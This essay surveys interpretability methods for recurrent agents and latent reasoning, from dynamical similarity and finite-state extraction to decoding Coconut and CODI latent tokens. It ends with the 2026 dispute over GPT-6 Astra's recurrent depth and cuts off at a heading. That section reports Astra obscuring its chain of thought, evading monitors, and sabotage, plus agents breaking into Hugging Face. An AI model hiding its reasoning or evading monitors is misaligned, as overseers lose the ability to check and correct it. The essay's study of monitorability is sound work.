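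The standard definition of "the same dynamics" is conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if there is a continuous one-to-one relabelling of states, φ, with a continuous inverse, such that φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every state x. This means that updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating. The two-unit network is conjugate to one that stores the sum in one unit and the difference in the other.

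Nobody knows φ in advance for two trained networks. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to get around this:

1. Record the states of both networks over time.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer list. A non-linear rule is often close to linear in such a list.
3. For each network, fit a matrix A that predicts the next list from the current one, after compressing both networks' lists to the same length.
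4. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings CA₂C⁻¹ as close as possible to A₁. The remaining difference is the distance between the two systems.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of four designs on the three-bit memory task. Comparing the shapes of the networks' activity grouped them by design, but dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) found distances close to zero between networks, with the designs mixed together. The DSA result is correct because all the networks solve the task with eight attractors arranged like the corners of a cube. The researchers also compared three kinds of network that make decisions differently, choosing inputs that made their average paths look identical. DSA distinguished the three kinds almost perfectly by using their responses to noise.

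Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that neither a small nor a large distance settles whether two systems are conjugate. When a relabelling bends or stretches the state space, there may be no rotation that aligns two conjugate systems. A rotation may also align two matrices without corresponding to any relabelling of states. Their alternative considers only alignments that come from a relabelling. In their tests, however, they supplied a family of relabellings that included the right one, which an interpreter of an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have.

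The first of these failures can be an advantage. If a value shrinks by 1% per step, its 69th power halves at each step (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), so by the strict definition a lasting memory and a brief transient have the same dynamics. An interpreter usually wants to distinguish them, and DSA does, because rotation leaves eigenvalues unchanged.

A more practical problem for agents is that inputs also change the state, so two identical agents in different surroundings may look different. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) fits one matrix for the effect of the current state and another for the effect of the input, then compares each separately across systems. In one test of how cleanly the methods separated simulated systems into their known groups, DSA scored 0.6 and InputDSA 0.94, with 1 as the best possible score. By this measure, high-performing recurrent networks trained by reinforcement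 learning resembled one another, while low-performing ones varied more.

As with other similarity scores, a match doesn't establish what the states represent. One agent's memory of a key and another's memory of a door may both be a pair of attractors with a saddle between them, so an interpreter still has to look at what sets each memory and how the agent uses it.

### When the state never settles

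Fixed points are less helpful when a network has too many of them. *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (2024) shows that in large random networks the number of fixed points rises sharply once the dynamics become chaotic. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether their method would work on more complicated ones.

Some states also keep moving without being chaotic. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of recurrent network on the same decision task, either on correct answers or by reinforcement learning, which is how most game-playing agents are trained. Networks trained on correct answers almost always settled at a fixed point while receiving the stimulus. Those trained by reinforcement learning often kept oscillating, especially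 when the evidence was ambiguous, but still stored the final decision at one of two fixed points. A search for fixed points alone could therefore find the decision but miss how the network processed the evidence.

A linear approximation around a fixed point can sometimes help explain an oscillation. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce waves at 51 different frequencies. Its state circled around a fixed point without coming near it, yet the eigenvalues at that point predicted the frequency very well. This isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere because, as *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains, a linear approximation around one fixed point can't describe a region that contains several of them, or a cycle, or chaos. Deciding how slow a "slow point" must be is also subjective.

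The theory behind the linear approximation also doesn't fully cover memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that the theorem justifying the approximation applies only to hyperbolic fixed points. In a network that updates in steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1, but a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue. The paper adds that this hasn't caused much trouble in practice.

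The biggest difficulty with agents is that their input keeps changing, partly because of their own actions. A fixed point shows where the state would settle if the input stayed constant. That may be informative when the agent can pause, as the Sokoban agent did during its extra ticks, but less so for a robot catching a ball. For the robot, it is better to fit a rule for how the state changes with the input and test its predictions on new episodes. Most language-model agents need a different approach because their memory is largely the text they reread. Some newer models, however, loop their layers and carry a latent state forward.

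The method works best when there are few attractors and the state spends most of its time near one of them. An interpreter can then summarise the three-bit network as a list of eight states and the pulses that move it between them, without knowing what any of the bits stand for.

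## Recovering symbols from a partly continuous code

The list of eight states for the three-bit network describes it in symbols, which are values from a fixed set with nothing in between. If the list also gives the next state for each combination of state and input, it is a finite-state machine. A person can draw a small machine on one page, follow it by hand and sometimes prove things about it, none of which is practical with columns of decimals. But the symbols may come from the interpreter's rounding and have no role in the agent.

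### Where the symbols can be

Some networks have a discrete code by design. In vector quantisation, the network keeps a numbered list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each activation with the nearest entry, so an interpreter can record the activation as "entry 17". Other designs build the latent state from categorical variables, each with a fixed number of values. In both cases the interpreter knows the exact boundaries between symbols, but training doesn't require a symbol such as entry 17 to have a single meaning. The symbols may also matter only in combination, and ten variables with ten values each allow ten billion combinations.

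Other agents combine a network with an explicit program, as AlphaZero does with its search, and the program's symbols are readable from the start. With MuZero, an interpreter can list the moves the search tried but can't read the predicted positions, which are latent states.

Many agents have continuous latent states and neither a codebook nor a search program. But the facts they need to track are often discrete, such as whether a door is locked.

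### A hidden switch

Suppose an agent needs to know whether a hidden switch is on. At each step the switch stays as it is with probability 0.9, and a sensor reports its position correctly 80% of the time. The best the agent can do is maintain a belief, which is the probability that the switch is on given all the readings so far.

1. The belief starts at 0.5. A positive reading raises it to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.
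2. Before the next reading, the switch may have flipped. The belief falls to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. A second positive reading raises it to (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92.

The agent has to represent its belief about the fact as a continuous probability, even though the fact itself is either on or off. An interpreter who sorts the agent's states into "probably on" and "probably off" gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.92 the same symbol. If the agent acts only when its belief reaches 0.9, the interpreter can't tell from that symbol whether it will act.

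| Readings, oldest first | Belief | Two-symbol summary | Does the agent act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.80 | probably on | no |
| + + | 0.92 | probably on | yes |
| − + + | 0.84 | probably on | no |
| − + + + | 0.93 | probably on | yes |

Adding a symbol for "two positive readings in a row" fixes the first two rows but gets the third wrong, because the earlier negative reading still counts. More symbols would fix more histories, but each would make the machine larger.

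### Beliefs as shapes

With two hidden states, every possible belief lies on a line from 0 to 1. With three, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The general name for such a shape is a simplex. If η is the current list of probabilities and T is a matrix giving, for each pair of hidden states, the chance of moving from one to the other while producing the observed token, the new belief is

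η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this formula to predict the shape of a network's activations. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens, giving it only the tokens. The correct beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal inside the triangle. Using linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, they found a plane on which the activations reproduced that fractal.

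A regression with 64 inputs might produce a fractal from almost any data, so the researchers also ran it with the beliefs shuffled among the sequences. The fractal disappeared, and the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on only 20% of the sequences, with the beliefs unshuffled, still worked on the rest.

Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. Different beliefs about this process can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an r² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens. The full geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the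 layers, so an interpreter who probed one layer at a time would have missed it.

In these experiments the researchers knew the hidden states, of which each process had at most five, and could calculate the right answer. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses anything like the formula to compute its beliefs. A transformer can't easily do so, because the formula processes tokens one after another, while attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, handles them in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention instead adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with older tokens counting for less. This produces a different fractal, which the next MLP block turns into the correct one.

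The same sum for the switch shows how misleading the intermediate stage could be. After two positive readings, the older contributes 0.24 and the newer 0.30, for a total of 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 1.04, which can't be a probability. The correct belief is 0.92. Someone who probed the network at this stage might conclude that it doesn't represent beliefs at all.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning also have reason to track beliefs, but only those that affect their choices. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in mazes and on hilly terrain that the agent could only partly observe. During training, the hidden states came to share more information with the correct beliefs about relevant variables and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones. Architectures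 whose hidden states shared more information with the relevant beliefs also earned more reward. The study measured this with mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence, so the results don't establish that the beliefs form a readable shape like the one in the transformers.

### Many hidden facts at once

The triangle becomes unmanageable when there are many hidden variables. Five variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief over all of them needs 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or ten in total. Keeping the beliefs separate loses no information as long as the observations don't make the variables dependent on each other.

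Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of the two a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so nothing in the 432 tokens showed that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, although the network had room for many more. Each process occupied its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others.

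The preference for separate beliefs persisted even when it hurt prediction. Replacing some tokens with random ones links the five beliefs, because a random token is noise for every process. Networks trained on this data still settled on about ten dimensions first and expanded later, when further training required it. Recurrent networks, which are closer to many game-playing agents, followed the pattern less cleanly as they got wider.

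This result is more hopeful than the fractured representation in Kumar and colleagues' skull network, because an interpreter could study one plane at a time. But the data came from processes with cleanly separated parts, and it's unclear how closely ordinary text resembles that data.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on real text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point into the same small subspace and checked whether the activations there fit a triangle or a higher simplex. This produced 13 candidates. A triangle can also appear without any mixing of beliefs, when three features cover three regions of one variable. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. If the mixture is real, a point's position in the whole triangle should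 predict the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three random groupings did.

Levinson then tried to steer the model from one corner to another. This required labels for the corners, and a second language model could recognise the corners well enough for only one of the five candidates. That candidate seems to concern grammatical person (I, you, they). Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best random grouping, and its predictive advantage vanished in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture should matter most. The two candidates with the strongest predictive evidence had no reliable corner labels, so Levinson did not test steering on them. The evidence for belief shapes in large language models is therefore still thin.

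### Turning a policy into a machine

An interpreter who doesn't know the hidden facts can try to extract a finite-state machine directly from the agent. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for recurrent agents that played Atari games:

1. Let the agent play, and record its memory and its encoding of the screen at every step.
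2. Train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the screen. Their middle layers may contain only the values −1, 0 and 1, so each has to turn a list of decimals into a discrete code and rebuild the list from it.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that everything it carries forward or observes passes through the codes. If it now plays worse, train it to match the original agent's action probabilities.
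4. Give each code that occurs its own symbol, and make a table of which memory symbol follows each pair of memory and observation symbols.
5. Merge equivalent memory symbols. Two are equivalent if the agent takes the same action in both and every observation leads from them to symbols that are themselves equivalent. Merge observations that always have the same effect.
6. Let the resulting machine play, and compare its score with the original's.

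A middle layer of 64 units allows about 3 × 10³⁰ codes. In Pong, the agent's memory used only 373 of them, and merging reduced those to three. The table gives the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest of them if several tied.

| Game | Memory codes used | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging | Machine's score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
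| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26 | 24 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173 | 13 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,898 | 8 | 30 | 423 | 773 |
| Space Invaders | 1,931 | 6 | 27 | 1,430 | 1,820 |

The machines showed how the agents used memory. In Pong, each observation leads to the same state whatever came before, so the agent doesn't use its memory. The Bowling agent ignores the screen. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which works because the game was deterministic. Koul and colleagues point out that this isn't obvious from watching the agent play. Although the Pong machine was complete and accurate, they did not work out what its ten observation symbols stand for.

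Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a different method on networks that accept or reject strings of letters. A learning algorithm tests the network on particular strings and proposes the smallest machine that fits the results. The researchers build a second, very coarse machine by dividing the network's latent states into a few regions. When the two machines classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on it. If the proposed machine is wrong, the algorithm revises it. Otherwise, a region was too coarse, and they split it.

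Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on small random languages, and for 36 of them the method recovered the exact machine that defined the language. From nine networks trained on ten-state machines, it extracted eight machines with 10 or 11 states and one with 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 letters. An older method, which splits each unit's range in half, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

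Those networks and games are small by current standards. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) describe a recent successor method in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a recurrent agent on a planning problem that it can only partly observe, then train a second network to imitate its actions using a fixed number of memory symbols. They have an exact model of the problem, so they can calculate the resulting machine's expected score instead of estimating it from trial runs. Machines with three memory symbols scored 0.99 on an interception problem, where the original agent scored 1.00, and 0.58 on a drone problem, where the original agent scored 0.61.

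A machine with only three memory symbols can still be too large for a person to read. Its action depends on both the memory symbol and the observation, and one of the problems has about 158,000 observations, so the full table could have nearly half a million entries, though a computer can still check it. The extraction also uses only the agent's observations and actions, not its latent states. A good score therefore shows that three symbols are enough to play well, but not that the agent's memory divides into three.

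### From states to programs

A list of states is sometimes the wrong kind of symbolic description. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise strings with balanced parentheses, which no finite machine can do for every depth of nesting. Each machine their algorithm produced was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one, so the list of states kept growing. This regular growth, visible only across successive machines, suggests a much shorter description, a program that adds one for each opening parenthesis and subtracts one for each closing parenthesis.

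The networks hadn't quite learned that program either. One network classified more than 44,000 training strings perfectly, but the search found a deeply nested string with one closing parenthesis too many that the network accepted. A program that states what the network ought to compute can therefore be neater than the network but describe it incorrectly.

Programs also use pointers, symbols that give an item's location but not its content. Language models may have something similar. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports that they reserve a small subspace of the residual stream for an index associated with a crucial token, which later layers can retrieve. If the same index works whatever the token is, it behaves like a symbol even though the network stores it as a list of decimals.

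### Symbols the agent doesn't use

Some finite-state machine can always be extracted from a recurrent network because, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, a network running at fixed numerical precision already is one, though an enormous one. The useful claim is that a much smaller machine describes the network, and this can be false even when the smaller machine plays well. The paper also warns that a proof about an extracted machine applies to the original network only under additional conditions, so proving that the machine never enters a dangerous state does not by itself prove that the agent never does.

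One way to detect imposed symbols is to test the boundaries between them. The test takes two histories that the machine assigns to the same state but that put the agent in rather different latent states, and gives both the same continuation. If the agent then behaves differently, the symbol has merged states that the agent distinguishes. For the switch, a symbol that merged one positive reading with two would fail immediately. Weiss and colleagues build a version of this test into their method. When two histories share a region but the proposed machine separates them, the algorithm looks for a continuation that should distinguish them and checks it on the network.

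Unfamiliar inputs are another good test, because a machine built from typical behaviour may have no symbol for a rare situation. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The original agent did so, but the extracted machine waited until the game timed out, even though Koul and colleagues had added random actions to the training games to make them more varied. Average reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of this failure because the situation comes up so rarely.

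Searching for difficult inputs works much better than sampling at random. Weiss and colleagues examined a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method eventually proposed a machine with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings. The researchers suspect that it failed to find a small, accurate machine because none could describe what the network had learned.

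Varying the number of symbols also helps. If the agent really uses a few discrete states, a code with more symbols should still shrink to the same small machine after merging. Koul and colleagues tested a network that checks whether a string has an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. With 8 units in the middle layer, their method produced 115 states and 96% accuracy. With 16 units, it produced the right four states and 100% accuracy, so the larger machine resulted from too coarse a code. In Pong, four different settings all gave three or four states, which is good evidence that the small machine is real. In Space Invaders, the settings gave between 6 and 12 states and none came close to the original score, so the agent probably relies on something that these codes left out.

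The most direct comparison removes the symbols altogether. On one of their harder problems, Hudák and colleagues found that the extracted machine fell further behind as the original agent improved. When they retrained the imitating network without the layers that force its memory into symbols, it matched the original agent, so the gap came from the restriction to a few symbols rather than from the imitation training.

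When a machine fails these tests, an interpreter can add more states or combine symbols with numbers. The hidden switch, for example, can be described as "on or off, with a probability", where the symbols stand for the switch's state and the number for the agent's uncertainty about it. The interpreter can then predict what the agent will do from a single threshold, at 0.9, instead of from a growing list of histories.

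## Reading reasoning that is never written down

Most language-model agents reason in text. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and uses them to continue. The chain of thought is incomplete and sometimes gives reasons other than the ones behind the answer, but anyone can read it. Latent reasoning moves some or all of these steps into internal states, so an interpreter has to recover them from activations. Researchers recovered the Sokoban agent's plans in much the same way, but they could draw those plans on the game board, and latent reasoning has no equivalent of the board.

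Developers have reason to want models that reason without writing, because many reasoning models write thousands of tokens per question, which is expensive. Text also carries less information than a model's activations can. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, chooses each token from a list of about 50,000, so a token carries at most about 16 bits. The activation behind that choice is a list of 768 numbers.

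### Two ways to think without writing

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. Later tokens can use earlier activations, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. The longest chain of dependent steps, or depth, therefore equals the number of layers, unless the model writes a token and starts again from the first layer. Latent reasoning makes the chain longer without writing tokens.

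One way is to feed the model's final activation back in as its next input. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two models of this kind, Coconut and CODI, which work as follows:

1. After the question, a special token signals the start of latent reasoning.
2. The model runs all its layers. Instead of turning the final activation into a word, it uses that activation as the next input, called a latent token. CODI first passes it through a small extra network.
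3. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, which was six in these experiments.
4. Another special token signals the end, and the model answers in text.

With six latent tokens, GPT-2 Small runs its 12 layers seven times before it outputs any text, so the computation can be up to 84 layers deep.

The other way is recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. In a typical version, the first few layers run once, a middle block runs several times on its own output, and the last few layers produce the next token. A model with four first layers, eight looped layers and four last layers has a depth of 40 if the loop runs four times, but stores only 16 layers. A looped model still writes out each token, so it can keep a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

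Coconut and CODI produce a handful of latent tokens, each of which may correspond to one step of reasoning, while a looped model produces a new state for every token on every pass, with no obvious division into steps. The text stays the same while the loop runs, so an interpreter could check whether the state settles at a fixed point, as in a recurrent network.

### Does the model need its latent tokens?

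Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and of Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times larger, on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug consists of arithmetic word problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA problems list relations such as "every A is a B", and the model has to determine whether something belongs to a category. For comparison, they also trained models that write out their reasoning and models that answer immediately.

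Latent reasoning looked impressive on ProsQA, where the GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 98.0%, compared with 74.2% for written reasoning and 76.0% for immediate answers. Earlier work attributed such results to searching many paths in parallel, which is hard to do in a single line of text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the latent tokens mattered by stopping the latent reasoning after zero to five tokens and comparing the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. On both logic datasets, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach the same answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it. The latent models might still search while processing the question, but they don't depend on the latent tokens to do so.

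The latent models' advantage seems to have come from their training on worked solutions, which the models that answer immediately never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained new models that could each answer immediately, reason in text or reason latently, so all three modes shared the same training. On the logic datasets, Coconut was then exactly as accurate when it reasoned latently as when it answered immediately, and CODI's accuracy in the two modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

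On arithmetic, in contrast, all the original models needed at least some of their latent tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable reasoning only there. But in the four models with three modes, latent reasoning had little advantage over immediate answers. It scored 0.9 and 5.9 points higher in two models and slightly lower in the other two. A model trained to rely on latent tokens may need them for problems that a differently trained model can solve without them.

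### Decoding a puzzle

In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected reasoning is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70.

The researchers decoded each latent state with one of the lenses for reading activations as words. They measured how strongly the state points towards each token in the model's vocabulary and listed the ten best matches. The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered Carmen's problem correctly. The table shows the numbers among the top three matches for each state. The model feeds back the first six states and computes a seventh before it begins to answer.

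| Latent state | Numbers among the top three matches | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 10 | inputs to the first multiplication |
| Second | 30, −20, 20 | first result |
| Third | none | unclear |
| Fourth | 5, 8 | inputs to the second multiplication |
| Fifth | 40, 7.0, 44 | second result |
| Sixth | 30 | first result again, ready to add |
| Seventh | 70, 74 | answer |

The order is easy to follow, but this method can rarely read signs such as "×" and "+" from the model's states, so an interpreter has to infer the operations. With ten candidates for every state, an interpreter might also find a plausible solution by luck. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, checking that the inputs to each step appear before its result. As a control, the program also searched for five solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps.

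When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered a problem correctly, the program found the standard solution in 54% of cases. This rose to 65% when the program accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when it could also take inputs directly from the question. For the other three models, the rate was 65–71% with numbers from the question but only 8–17% without them, because their latent states mostly contain results and not inputs. The program found at least one of the five unrelated solutions in only 2–8% of cases.

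The 65–93% range is probably somewhat inflated. In a one-step problem, the question can supply both inputs and the correct answer supplies the result, so the program may succeed without finding anything in the latent states. Counting numbers from the question also makes the control less demanding, since numbers from another problem's solution are less likely to appear there. But the longer solutions require intermediate results such as 30 and 40, and the difference from the control is large.

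The program also found a correct solution in 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong, but in these cases the states represented an incorrect solution more strongly. An interpreter who already knows the right answer could therefore find the right reasoning in a state and miss the incorrect reasoning that led to the model's answer.

### Verifying a trace without knowing the solution

An interpreter of an unfamiliar agent usually has no worked solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method for this case:

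1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in each latent state as the result of a possible step.
2. List the ways to obtain it by arithmetic from numbers in the question, earlier results, or numbers in the state just before. In Carmen's problem, 40 could be 5 × 8 or 30 + 10.
3. Change one of the inputs in the question, run the model again, and see whether the result changes as predicted. With nine sudokus instead of eight, 5 × 8 becomes 5 × 9, so the state should now give 45. If the model had added 30 and 10, it should still give 40.
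4. Make three such changes for each candidate step, and keep the step if enough of the predictions succeed.
5. Starting from the final answer, join the surviving steps into a complete trace.

They tried this on 460 problems with no repeated numbers, so it was always clear which number to change. For correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method produced a complete trace in 93% of cases when each step needed only one successful prediction, 84% when each needed two, and 67% when each needed all three. The Llama version of Coconut did up to 49 points worse. CODI's results changed by at most 8 points between the smaller and larger base models, so size alone doesn't explain Coconut's drop.

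The method recovered a complete trace from the GPT-2 version of Coconut up to 62 percentage points less often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong. But the method itself causes some of the gap, because it accepts only correct arithmetic. If the model calculates 5 × 8 as 45, no correct calculation may explain the resulting state. A missing trace is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, but the method works worst on wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

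Changing the question gives much better evidence than finding a suggestive number, because it shows that a state varies with the right inputs in the right way. But it doesn't show that the model uses that state to produce its answer. The model could calculate 40 elsewhere and leave a copy in the latent token, just as BERT's activations contain phrase boundaries that its word predictions don't need. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore describe their evidence as correlational and the decoded traces as plausible hypotheses. A direct test would replace the representation of 40 with one of 45 and check whether the answer becomes 75.

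### From small models to large ones

These models were unusually likely to be readable. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with latent tokens, one step at a time. CODI is trained alongside a model that reasons in text, and training pulls an important internal state towards the corresponding state in that model. Both therefore learn from solutions that people can follow, and there are few other sensible ways to solve school arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the readable traces may be an artifact of this training and that the same decoding may fail on models that learn latent reasoning from the start.

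A large model trained by reward would have much more freedom. If only the final answer is rewarded, nothing requires the intermediate states to resemble words or to divide into the steps a person would take. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that models able to reason privately for long enough will learn concepts people don't understand. These would be unnamed distinctions in Pierucci and colleagues' sense. We can't judge from the small models how likely this is, because their training steered them away from it.

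The verification method also depends on knowing what effect a changed input should have. If 5 × 8 in a problem becomes 5 × 9, anyone can work out the new result. But when an agent is deciding whether to deceive someone, there is no formula for how its next state should change if that person becomes more suspicious. An interpreter would first have to find a rule from earlier examples, and could then test it.

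The experiments show that humans can sometimes understand latent reasoning. They also suggest that an interpreter should first check whether a model needs its latent steps, since there is little point in decoding a plan from states the model can do without. The findings for Coconut and CODI may not apply to looped models, which have a different design and no supervised step for each state.

### The dispute over Astra

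Looped models became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" commonly means reasoning in internal states that people can't read.

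The report caused alarm partly because researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had jointly called the year before for preserving readable chains of thought. Investigators had also relied on such chains to work out what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

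Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. By comparison, six latent tokens multiply GPT-2 Small's depth by seven.

Some critics were partly reassured. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but welcomed the news that the increase in depth seemed small. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about twice the depth of GPT-4, but feared it could gradually lead to many more loops. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) likewise found that several experts feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because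 other companies might copy and extend the technique.

Critics also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the figure. *What is neuralese?* adds that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI can raise later, in which case a low number now is little guarantee that it will stay low. This seems to me the strongest objection, but it concerns future models and does not show that Astra's own reasoning is opaque.

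Depth is also an imperfect measure of how much a model can do without writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may take people about ten times as long as those earlier models could manage. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training. If the increase is real, limiting depth alone won't ensure that a model writes down its reasoning, because each layer can also become more capable.

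Astra's chains of thought are also less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They are often shorter and leave out evidence that a monitor needs. Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write them, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. However, it did not manage to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its chain of thought detected much more of its sabotage than monitors with access to the chain of thought alone.

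The cause is still in dispute. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the wider loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. In *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), Pachocki says monitoring is getting harder because training increasingly has to supervise text mixed up with the reasoning, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* counters that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend, and lists recurrent depth and accidental training pressure on the chain of thought among the possible causes.

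OpenAI could test the role of recurrence by running Astra with fewer loops, much as Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short, and by training a similar model without loops. Outsiders can't do either. The system card's section on training doesn't describe the architecture, and none of the updates OpenAI listed through September 29 gave the number of loops or the layers involved. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations directly. One of its employees, who posts as roon, predicted that such monitors would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Greenblatt replied that this could happen simply because chains of thought had lost nearly all their value.

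## Translating activations into words

A monitor that reads activations can score one concept, as a probe does, or describe the activations in words. With words, the interpreter doesn't have to guess the right concept in advance. But a fluent description can sound right even when it doesn't match the activation, so it helps to decide what a translation should preserve before looking at how the methods work.

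### Messages between agents

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas and colleagues (2017) studied agents that had invented their own messages, each a list of numbers. People learn to translate between human languages from existing translations, but none existed for these messages. Recording what a person and an agent send in the same situation wouldn't have been enough, because the two messages might serve different purposes.

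Andreas and colleagues relied instead on the environment that people and agents share. They defined a message's meaning as what it implies about the sender's situation, given what the listener can already observe. The best translation is the human message that implies the most similar thing. Suppose the key-and-door agent transmits a message to a partner, and records of many games give the following probabilities:

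| Situation | Agent's message | "I have the key" | "I have the key and the door is shut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, door shut | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Key, door shut | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| No key, door open | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Key, door open | 10% | 50% | 0% |

One simple measure of distance is half the sum of the differences in a column. By this measure, the first sentence is 40 points from the agent's message and the second is 20, so the second is the better translation. Even the best translation may be far from the message, and a large remaining distance is a sign that the available words leave something out.

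Later layers of a network use an activation much as a listener uses a message. A good translation should therefore preserve what the activation implies about the situation and what it leads the model to do.

### The logit lens

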